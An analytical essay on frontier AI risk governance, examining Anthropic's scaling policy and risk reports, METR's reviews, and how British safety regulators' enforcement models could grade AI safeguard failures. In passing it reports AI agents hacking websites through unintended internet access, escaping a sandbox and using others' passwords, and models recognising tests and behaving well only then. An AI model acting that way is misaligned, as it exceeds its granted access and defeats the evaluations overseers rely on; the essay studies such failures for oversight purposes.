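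Omitting these elicitation methods could have hidden a real danger. One of the methods is to let a model try a task several times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record a 10% success rate, but a user who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a good answer will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was below a threshold.

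Without the safety margin, Anthropic might have trained a later model past a threshold before the next round of tests and missed a danger. Anthropic said it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its techniques, so it had relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic found and graded these shortfalls itself, and it deserves credit for publishing the grades. But it was judging its own work when it said it believed the incomplete tests hadn't missed much. Repeating the tests with the missing methods would have given better evidence, especially if someone outside the company had done it.

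### The original design

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 and based it on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a set level of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, addressed the risk that people with fairly modest resources might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

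Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic replaced the design on February 24, 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better classifiers and apply ASL-3 from May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and developers had released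 more powerful models by the time such studies ended.

Anthropic had similar trouble assessing AI research capabilities. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that the threshold was getting harder to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked.

The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by then, but they had moved slowly. It argued that if it paused while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

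Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had described pressure to find that models hadn't crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund also cite this pressure in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

Version 3.0 moved the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

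### What the policy requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since July 8, 2026. It covers four threats:

- Models that help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- Models that replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
- Misaligned models that commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, such as inside an AI company.
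- Models that automate research so thoroughly that fast progress threatens international security.

Each threat still has a threshold. For the two weapons threats, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the others, it mostly promises to work on certain safeguards and report on the risk.

Anthropic's main duty under its safety framework is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly more risk than earlier ones through misalignment or automated research. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the residual risk and discuss whether that risk has crossed the threshold. Unlike a capability threshold, this analysis takes account of safeguards.

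Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk but justifies continuing largely because its own models add little to that risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

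Because much can change in six months, Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. A slow determination would therefore delay the analysis without breaking the deadline.

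External review is compulsory only when the Trust requests it, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. The company would delay development if it had such a model, clearly led its rivals, and lacked a strong argument that the risk was contained.

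### When the board hears about a breach

Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. But the company promises to notify the board promptly only if it determines that a report is substantiated and "involves a material safety risk". It can also choose to tell the public.

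The board would normally learn from the quarterly update that a test finished three days late, but it should be told at once if a test on a dangerous model was skipped. This seems a reasonable use of directors' time. The NRC similarly issues formal notices mainly for violations graded worse than Green.

Anthropic's two-part test has no exception for wilful violations or interference with oversight, which the NRC handles separately from its risk grades. If an employee falsified the record of a test that would have gone well anyway, the company could decide that the breach posed no material risk and needn't be reported to the board promptly.

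The coding agent's use of other people's passwords would fail the other half of the test because it broke no rule. This notification rule therefore wouldn't require managers to tell the board, though they still could, and the next Risk Report might cover the problem.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would check that Anthropic had published its reports on time and sent them to the right people. A report that met these requirements but badly underestimated a risk could pass, so the review can't replace an outside check on the risk analysis.

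### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, describes a gap in the company's protection against known kinds of biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic began running its blocking classifiers in May 2025 but didn't extend them to the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging that would have let reviewers see the traffic.

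About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

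Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The search supports this, but how strongly depends on how many dangerous conversations the Claude model missed. The deliberate tests could help measure that, because Anthropic knows they were attempts to get dangerous help and could check what share of them the model had flagged.

The discovery also led the company to see "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its other safeguards, and it raised its February grade for the risk from "very low" to "low". The gap, like the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, was a warning even if it caused no harm.

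Neither kind of policy prevented this gap. Anthropic had declared ASL-3 safeguards active in May 2025, the month the gap opened. When it published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the gap was still open and Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The same kind of omission made the estimate for the Davis-Besse reactor too low. The new policy did require Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, and in this case Anthropic publicly corrected its earlier grade.

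If an employee had reported the gap as a breach, the board might not have heard about it promptly. Anthropic would first have had to judge that the risk was material, and it concluded in its own analysis that the gap had probably caused no added danger.

### A grade in words

The result for biological weapons is a grade of "low", with no number or range. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, none of the four threats got a grade above "low". Readers can't tell from these grades how much more risk "low" means than "very low", or whether the correction changed the estimated risk by a factor of two or a hundred.

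The section on misalignment has a more mathematical structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the argument into eight claims. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company splits the risk into types of misalignment, and treats each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

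But Anthropic mostly describes the terms in words rather than numbers. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely", and says the resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean a 1 in 100 chance of misalignment, with safeguards preventing two-thirds of the harm, which gives a risk of about 1 in 300. Another might assume a 1 in 20 chance, with safeguards preventing half the harm, which gives 1 in 40. Both readers could accept the whole analysis, yet their risk estimates would differ by a factor of more than seven.

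Mowshowitz also doubts that safeguards would help much in this case. Pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about would already have escaped its tests, so it might well escape the other protections too. Mowshowitz accepts that current models probably don't have this problem, but questions whether the company would notice if they did. In one evaluation, agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review that it began after the events at OpenAI.

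Those incidents help explain why Anthropic raised the misalignment grade from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the change, according to The Next Web. Adding some allowance for uncertainty was sensible, because the incidents had shown that Anthropic could miss things. But because Anthropic expressed the risk only in words, nobody outside the company can check whether it added enough.

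### METR's dispute over automated research

METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, agreed with Anthropic's low grade for automated research but questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the threshold. Unlike the grade, the threshold includes a number. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled from its earlier rate. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

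Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose better methods and more computing power together improve models in a normal year as much as a ninefold increase in scale would. At double the rate, a year's progress would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In the August report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its main software, and that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company's clearest tests had become too easy to measure further gains, which made the judgement harder. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

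METR estimated from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports.

Those figures describe the situation in October. For the models covered by the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks were low but that it was "plausible" the models had crossed the threshold. Both can be true because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Models might be speeding up research enough to cause problems in a year or two without being able to cause a disaster now.

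Even a numerical threshold left room for dispute, because the confidence interval includes rates above and below two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite about the position in November. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The answer matters, even though both sides think the risk was low, because it affects whether Anthropic needs an external review. When Anthropic decides that its models are below the threshold, they don't count as "highly capable", and it needs a review only if the Trust asks for one. The Trust hadn't asked when the August report came out, but Anthropic invited METR to do a review anyway. A company with more to hide could use the same rule to avoid external review.

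METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have a second opinion, but they can check little of the evidence behind it.

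In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an outside reviewer, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines METR had anticipated.

METR's access has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Under terms announced in October, six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.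 Anthropic can request redactions in set categories but can't block publication.

### Whether reports can replace promises

Critics of the new policy mainly object that Anthropic replaced a promise with its own judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

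The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But they add that the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. Some people lost trust in Anthropic as a result and may reasonably doubt its new commitments.

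Anthropic has also kept changing the thresholds. In May 2026 it narrowed the one for new biological weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers and now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might therefore have met the old one.

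Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about, which may be true. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. Otherwise they will find reasons to make exceptions whenever they are in a hurry to release a model. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made seemingly good decisions so far about what to release, and expects them to act on an obvious danger even if it crosses no threshold.

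The best defence of the rewrite is that a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep is worse than no promise. Williams and Freund consider three options for the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to proceed anyway, which would have encouraged it to argue that any added risk was small. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and explain why.

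Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive because the Risk Reports cover internal models and explain why the company went ahead. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also warn that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

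Anthropic's safety roadmap is a list of public goals that the company doesn't treat as binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks one of these goals as completed in October, almost three months early. The company had promised to get better than its outside bug hunters at finding ways past its biological filters. It compared the two sets of results itself and decided that it had succeeded.

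Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft of the August report. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, which is more open than most companies would be. But a Claude model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, particularly on whether Claude models are safe.

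Honesty about the risk also matters less if nothing follows from it. When the NRC grades a finding White, the plant normally faces more oversight whether or not its owners agree. A worse grade in a Risk Report has no comparable fixed consequence. Williams and Freund point out that if a company called the risk unacceptable in its report but still justified a release, it wouldn't cause the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause.

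Anthropic could restore some fixed duties without promising things it can't do alone. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level. Anthropic could also let the Trust or an outside reviewer decide whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, so that the company would no longer control whether an external review is required.

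## Grading an event when probabilities are poorly known

People outside Anthropic can't tell how high a risk would have to be before the company stopped calling it "low". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, also grades risks in words, but its inspectors compare each danger with the standard the employer should have met. The size of the shortfall largely determines what they do next. They don't normally calculate probabilities, because doing so for every workplace danger would be impractical.

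The method comes from HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2013), a seven-step guide for inspectors. Inspectors can depart from its result but have to record why.

### The risk gap

An inspector chooses the problem to assess and deals at once with any risk of serious injury. The inspector then judges the actual risk by asking what harm is credible, how likely it is, and how many people it could affect. The inspector rates the harm as serious, significant or minor, and its likelihood as probable, possible, remote or negligible. "Serious" covers death, permanent disability and injuries that need immediate hospital treatment.

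Next, the inspector works out the benchmark risk, which is the risk that would remain if the employer did everything the relevant standard requires. The difference between the actual and benchmark risks is the risk gap. HSE gives three examples:

| Danger | Actual risk | Benchmark risk |
|---|---|---|
| An unguarded rotating bar on a lathe | Serious injury is probable | No likelihood of serious injury |
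| Unsafe use of dental X-rays | Serious injury is possible | Remote likelihood of minor injury |
| A fall while installing a concrete floor, where edge barriers are impossible | Serious injury is possible | Minor injury is possible, because nets or air bags catch the worker |

A risk gap can be nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme, and the gap for the lathe is extreme. It would be extreme even if the lathe had never injured anyone, because HSE tells inspectors to grade the potential for harm, not what happened. In the third example, the employer isn't responsible for the remaining risk of bruises. The NRC similarly subtracts a reactor's baseline risk before it grades a finding.

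The inspector then considers the authority of the standard, meaning how clearly someone had told the employer what to do. A "defined" standard is a minimum set by law or an approved code. An "established" standard comes from other published or well-known guidance. An "interpretative" standard is one that specialists hold but haven't generally published, or that the inspector works out from first principles. The gap and the standard together give the action that HSE initially expects:

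| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme** | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| **Substantial** | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| **Moderate** | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| **Nominal** | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

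This is more lenient towards employers who had little guidance, which seems fair. But an extreme gap leads to a formal notice even if nobody had published a standard. This matters for AI, where many dangers are too new for anyone to have written a rule about them.

The inspector can then adjust the action, usually by one level, according to the employer's record. Earlier incidents, previous warnings and cutting corners to save money all count against the employer. Serious actual harm does too, so luck can affect the punishment even though it doesn't affect the risk gap. Finally, the inspector considers the public interest and reviews the result with a manager.

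### Administrative breaches

Some legal duties don't directly control a risk, such as the duty to report accidents. HSE doesn't use the risk gap for these. Inspectors ask how much of the required arrangement is missing, and use a separate table:

| How much is missing | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absent:** the employer doesn't report accidents | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
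| **Inadequate:** the employer reports only deaths and major injuries | Improvement notice | Letter | Verbal warning |
| **Minor:** the fault has little effect and is easy to fix | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

The imaginary AI company did its test three days late, which would probably count as minor and bring a verbal warning. If the company had a legal duty to do the test and never did it, an inspector could issue a notice without showing that the omission had made anyone less safe. HSE's reason is that missing arrangements can undermine a safety system or be evidence of poor management.

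HSE doesn't usually prosecute over administrative breaches alone, but it normally expects to prosecute people who intentionally obstruct inspectors, or who wilfully give false information about something that creates a significant risk. Like the NRC, it considers more than measured risk when it responds to dishonesty.

The choice of table isn't always obvious. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* guidance on health risks tells inspectors to consider the hazard, because a missing document is more likely to be a matter of risk when the hazard is more dangerous. By this reasoning, an inspector would use the risk table if a safety test were missing for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and the administrative table if the same test were missing for a translation tool.

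### Two notices with different triggers

An improvement notice is a compliance trigger. According to HSE's *Types of notice*, an inspector can serve one on a person who is breaking a health and safety law, or has broken one and will probably continue or repeat the breach. The inspector has to name the law in the notice and allow at least 21 days to comply, and an appeal suspends the notice.

To issue a prohibition notice, an inspector must believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury, but does not have to calculate a probability or find that anyone has broken a law. The notice can require the activity to stop immediately, and it stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it.

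British law on prohibition notices used to require the risk to be "imminent", but no longer does. OpenAI requires a threat to be imminent before it contacts the police about a user. A mistaken referral is more serious than a mistaken prohibition notice, because it can put someone in jail rather than just stop some work. But the British change shows that a regulator can act on a serious risk without having to say when the harm will occur.

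Inspectors can serve a prohibition notice and an improvement notice over the same problem. They might prohibit the use of a defective scaffold and also require the company to improve the maintenance that left it defective. If stopping a process suddenly would be dangerous, they can delay the prohibition so that workers can shut the process down safely.

A similar power over AI could cover the coding agent that uses other people's passwords without breaking any rule. Legislators would have to adapt it, because a British prohibition notice concerns personal injury, not stolen data. They would also have to trust officials to stop a commercial product based on their opinion. British law limits the power to risks of serious injury and allows an appeal.

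Most risks don't justify a prohibition notice. HSE's *Enforcement decision* says that the agency's enforcement model doesn't require action if an employer is complying with the law but some risk of injury remains. Because British employers also have general safety duties, inspectors can sometimes derive a standard from first principles. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks from AI is somewhat similar, but California's SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow the framework it wrote.

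### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

An AI regulator using HSE's method would need a benchmark for how much risk an AI model may pose, and no agreed benchmark exists. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed setting risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

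Koessler and colleagues suggested deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in three steps. Companies or, preferably, regulators would first define the risk threshold. Analysts would then build risk models, which map how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. Finally, they would identify the capabilities that would push the risk above the threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

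Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model makes the difference in a successful biological attack. Analysts expect 50 people a year to make a serious attempt, and expect safeguards to stop 99% of them from getting useful help. The yearly chance is then roughly:

50 × 0.01 × the increase in each person's chance of success

To stay within the limit, the model must not raise each person's chance of success by more than 1 in 5,000. That level of help becomes the capability threshold, and a model above it needs stronger safeguards. If 500 people a year would try, the threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. So someone has to estimate the number of attackers, even if the company's final rule covers only what the model can do.

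Risk thresholds would let a company apply the same limit to different dangers, so that it wouldn't spend heavily on one while neglecting another just as large. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the company would have a reason to produce low risk estimates, and even honest estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set those capability thresholds.

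They also noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if few attackers have access to the model.

The proposal has had more influence on researchers than on companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the advice to begin with a few scenarios and recommended thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Companies have mostly not published such limits, but researchers have made more progress on risk models.

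### A numerical model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divided one kind of cyberattack into six quantities. These were the number of attackers, how often each would try, the chance of getting through each of three stages, and the damage from a successful attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a similar approach to nine attack scenarios. Their basic calculation was:

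expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each quantity for attackers who used little or no AI, drawing on past attacks and reports about known criminals. They then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could complete harder tasks on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nine security experts gave estimates with confidence intervals for one scenario, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Software then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a range for the total damage.

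In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems available at the time than without AI. The estimates rose significantly further when AI was assumed to do every task in the two tests reliably. All four quantities contributed to the increase. Of the 14 kinds of step in a standard catalogue of attacks, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

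The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the AI tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. Some experts were far more confident than others. The language models gave narrower ranges than the experts and often predicted less added risk, but their ranges were not necessarily more accurate.

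Disagreements about each quantity can multiply. If one expert's estimates are three times as high as another's for all four quantities, their final estimates will differ by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If the disagreements are unrelated, so that each expert is sometimes the higher one, they partly cancel and the final estimates will typically differ by a factor of about nine, which would still be enough to change a grade in many schemes.

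Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts pinpoint their disagreements, which is a good reason to publish them. The numbers also need frequent updating. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown browser flaws, so the estimates for very capable AI are probably now more relevant than those for the best systems of 2025.

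### A filter that fails for ten days

Suppose the imaginary company also runs a public chatbot, with a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An update disables the filter, and ten days pass before an engineer notices. The company's experts think a year without the filter would add between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 to the chance of a catastrophe. These numbers are invented.

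As with the reactor pump, the simplest estimate multiplies the yearly figure by the fraction of the year that the fault lasted:

| Estimate for a year without the filter | Calculation | Risk added by the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10/365 × 0.0001 | About 3 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10/365 × 0.001 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10/365 × 0.01 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Nobody has set grades for AI catastrophes, but the NRC's limits for core damage can serve as an example. On that scale, the outage is White under the lowest estimate, Yellow under the middle one and Red under the highest. The company knows exactly how long the filter was off, but still can't say which grade is right.

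Different ways of averaging the estimates give different grades. If the experts think 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 200 per year, which makes the outage Red. If they instead use the geometric mean, 1 in 1,000, the outage is Yellow. The first average is the right one for expected harm, but almost all of it comes from the 1 in 100 estimate, so the grade depends mainly on whether that estimate is credible.

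The range is still useful, because none of it would make the outage Green, the lowest grade. The yearly figure would have to be below about 1 in 27,000 for Green and above about 1 in 270 for Red. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on which side of those limits it falls, as they already do here for the Green limit.

### Grading the same outage in words

A British inspector would first ask whether the filter was still off. If it was, and this created a risk of serious injury, the company would have to stop serving the chatbot, or at least stop it answering questions about biology, until the filter worked again. The inspector wouldn't need to grade the event first, and waiting for a grade would prolong the danger.

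Once the filter was working, the inspector would grade what had happened. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has its own version of the method in its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*. This version is easier to apply to a filter because it combines the possible consequences with the state of the controls. If the consequences could be serious, the risk level is nominal when the controls are acceptable, substantial when they are weakened, and extreme when they are absent or inadequate.

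| Factor | Facts of the outage | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | A biological attack could kill many people | Serious |
| **Reach** | Anyone could use the chatbot, and an attack could have many victims | Supports treating this as a multiple-casualty risk |
| **Remaining safeguards** | The model still refused most dangerous requests, and staff could still ban accounts | Weakened |
| **Exposure time** | Ten days | Long enough for someone to find and use the gap |

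The result is "substantial". If testers had found that a well-known jailbreak easily got past the model's own refusals, the remaining safeguards would be inadequate and the result would be "extreme".

The inspector then needs a standard. Suppose the company had promised the filter in a published framework that the law required it to follow. That promise is closest to an established standard, because the company chose the safeguard itself but clearly and publicly committed to it. ONR would then expect to send an enforcement letter if the risk were substantial. If the risk were extreme, it would expect to use a formal notice or similar power, and to consider prosecution.

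HSE's table would lead to an improvement notice even for the substantial gap. Two British regulators can therefore use the same words and take different actions. An AI regulator that copied the words would still have to decide how strongly to respond to each grade.

The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to choose between a probability of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100. The inspector instead judges whether the remaining safeguards were good enough, which the company can partly test by sending dangerous requests to the model with the filter off. The company can't run a similar test to find out how many people want to commit a biological attack.

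However, neither British table includes exposure time as a set factor. An outage of ten minutes could get the same grade as one of ten months, unless the inspector considered duration when judging likelihood. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), asks its inspectors to do something similar for health risks. Its version of the model (ORR, 2023) gives the example of a worker who cuts wood all day without dust extraction, who is more likely to develop asthma than a volunteer who does it once.

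An AI scheme could use fixed steps, such as lowering the grade by one level for outages under an hour and raising it for those over a month. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether a company had followed them.

Reach also needs more care for a chatbot than for a factory. HSE counts the people who might get hurt, but the number of people who can use a chatbot matters too, because any of them might be an attacker. An outage that exposed the unfiltered model only to fifty vetted employees would be less likely to lead to an attack, though an attack could be just as deadly.

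### What doesn't transfer from factories and reactors

#### Attackers who adapt

A disabled filter becomes more dangerous when would-be attackers find out about it, whereas an unguarded lathe is equally dangerous whether or not anyone has heard about the missing guard. In British rail guidance that has since been replaced, ORR (2013) said that the enforcement model wasn't intended to cover deliberate rule breaking or crimes by third parties, and misuse of an AI model is that kind of behaviour.

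The simple calculation based on exposure time is also unreliable when attackers can learn of the outage. If one person a year would normally make a serious attempt, the expected number in ten days is about 0.03. If news of the outage spreads and 20 people try during those ten days, the number is about 730 times as high. The danger may also continue after the repair, because an attacker can save the instructions and use them months later.

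For security, ONR tells inspectors to assume that an attack is certain. The government describes the kinds of attack that a nuclear site must be ready for, and inspectors judge how well the site's protections would stop such attacks. An AI regulator could do the same with biological misuse, and would not need to guess how many attackers there are. But it then could not give priority to the weaknesses that people are most likely to exploit.

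#### Copies and layers that fail together

A broken safety guard in one factory usually doesn't affect the guards in other factories, but a faulty filter released by an AI company can leave every customer's copy unprotected at once. Several safeguards on the same model can also share a weakness.

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one request in 50 uses a trick that defeats all three, about one in 48 gets through, which is 21 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately might not reveal this shared weakness.

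The British rail regulator, ORR, treats a large railway company as a single organisation, so a warning about a fault in the southwest of England counts against the company if the same fault appears in the northeast. An AI regulator could usefully do the same with models, treating a fault found in one copy as a fault in every copy unless the developer showed otherwise.

#### Models that behave differently in tests

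A model may refuse a dangerous request in a test partly because it recognises the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. A refusal during testing therefore may not show that the model would refuse the same request in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of 100 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only one out of 1,000 tests, and will underestimate the problem tenfold. An inspector could then wrongly call the remaining safeguards acceptable. This problem affects safeguards that depend on the model's good behaviour more than it affects external ones, such as a limit on which computers the model can reach.

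#### Too little experience of failure

HSE's inspectors can sensibly call an injury "probable" or "remote" without calculating how often lathes injure people, because they know their industries and have guidance based on many past accidents. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so an inspector's choice of word could be as uncertain as an expert's choice of number, and the uncertainty would be harder to see.

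A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. If they occurred at random once a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence only against rates of about one a year or more. Equally strong evidence that the rate was below 1 in 100 per year would require about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

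Smaller failures are more common and can provide some of the missing evidence. A company can count how often its filters stop working, how long each outage lasts and how often another safeguard catches what the filters miss. These counts replace guesses about the safeguards with measurements, though they don't show how many people are planning attacks.

### What a cautious default would cost

One response to poor evidence is to assume the worse grade until the company shows that a better one is justified. The regulators differ on how cautious to be. HSE's guidance on health risks uses the most credible outcome rather than the worst case, and the NRC tells its analysts not to lean towards caution just because they are uncertain. But for train collisions and other events that could kill many members of the public, ORR always sets the benchmark risk at negligible, because it reasons that the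 company should have measures to stop such events from ever happening.

A cautious default would help most with the lack of failure data and with adaptive attackers. The company would no longer benefit when nobody can prove that an attack was likely. It also has the best access to the evidence, so it makes sense to require the company to produce it. For models that may recognise tests, the default could give little weight to good test results unless other evidence supported them.

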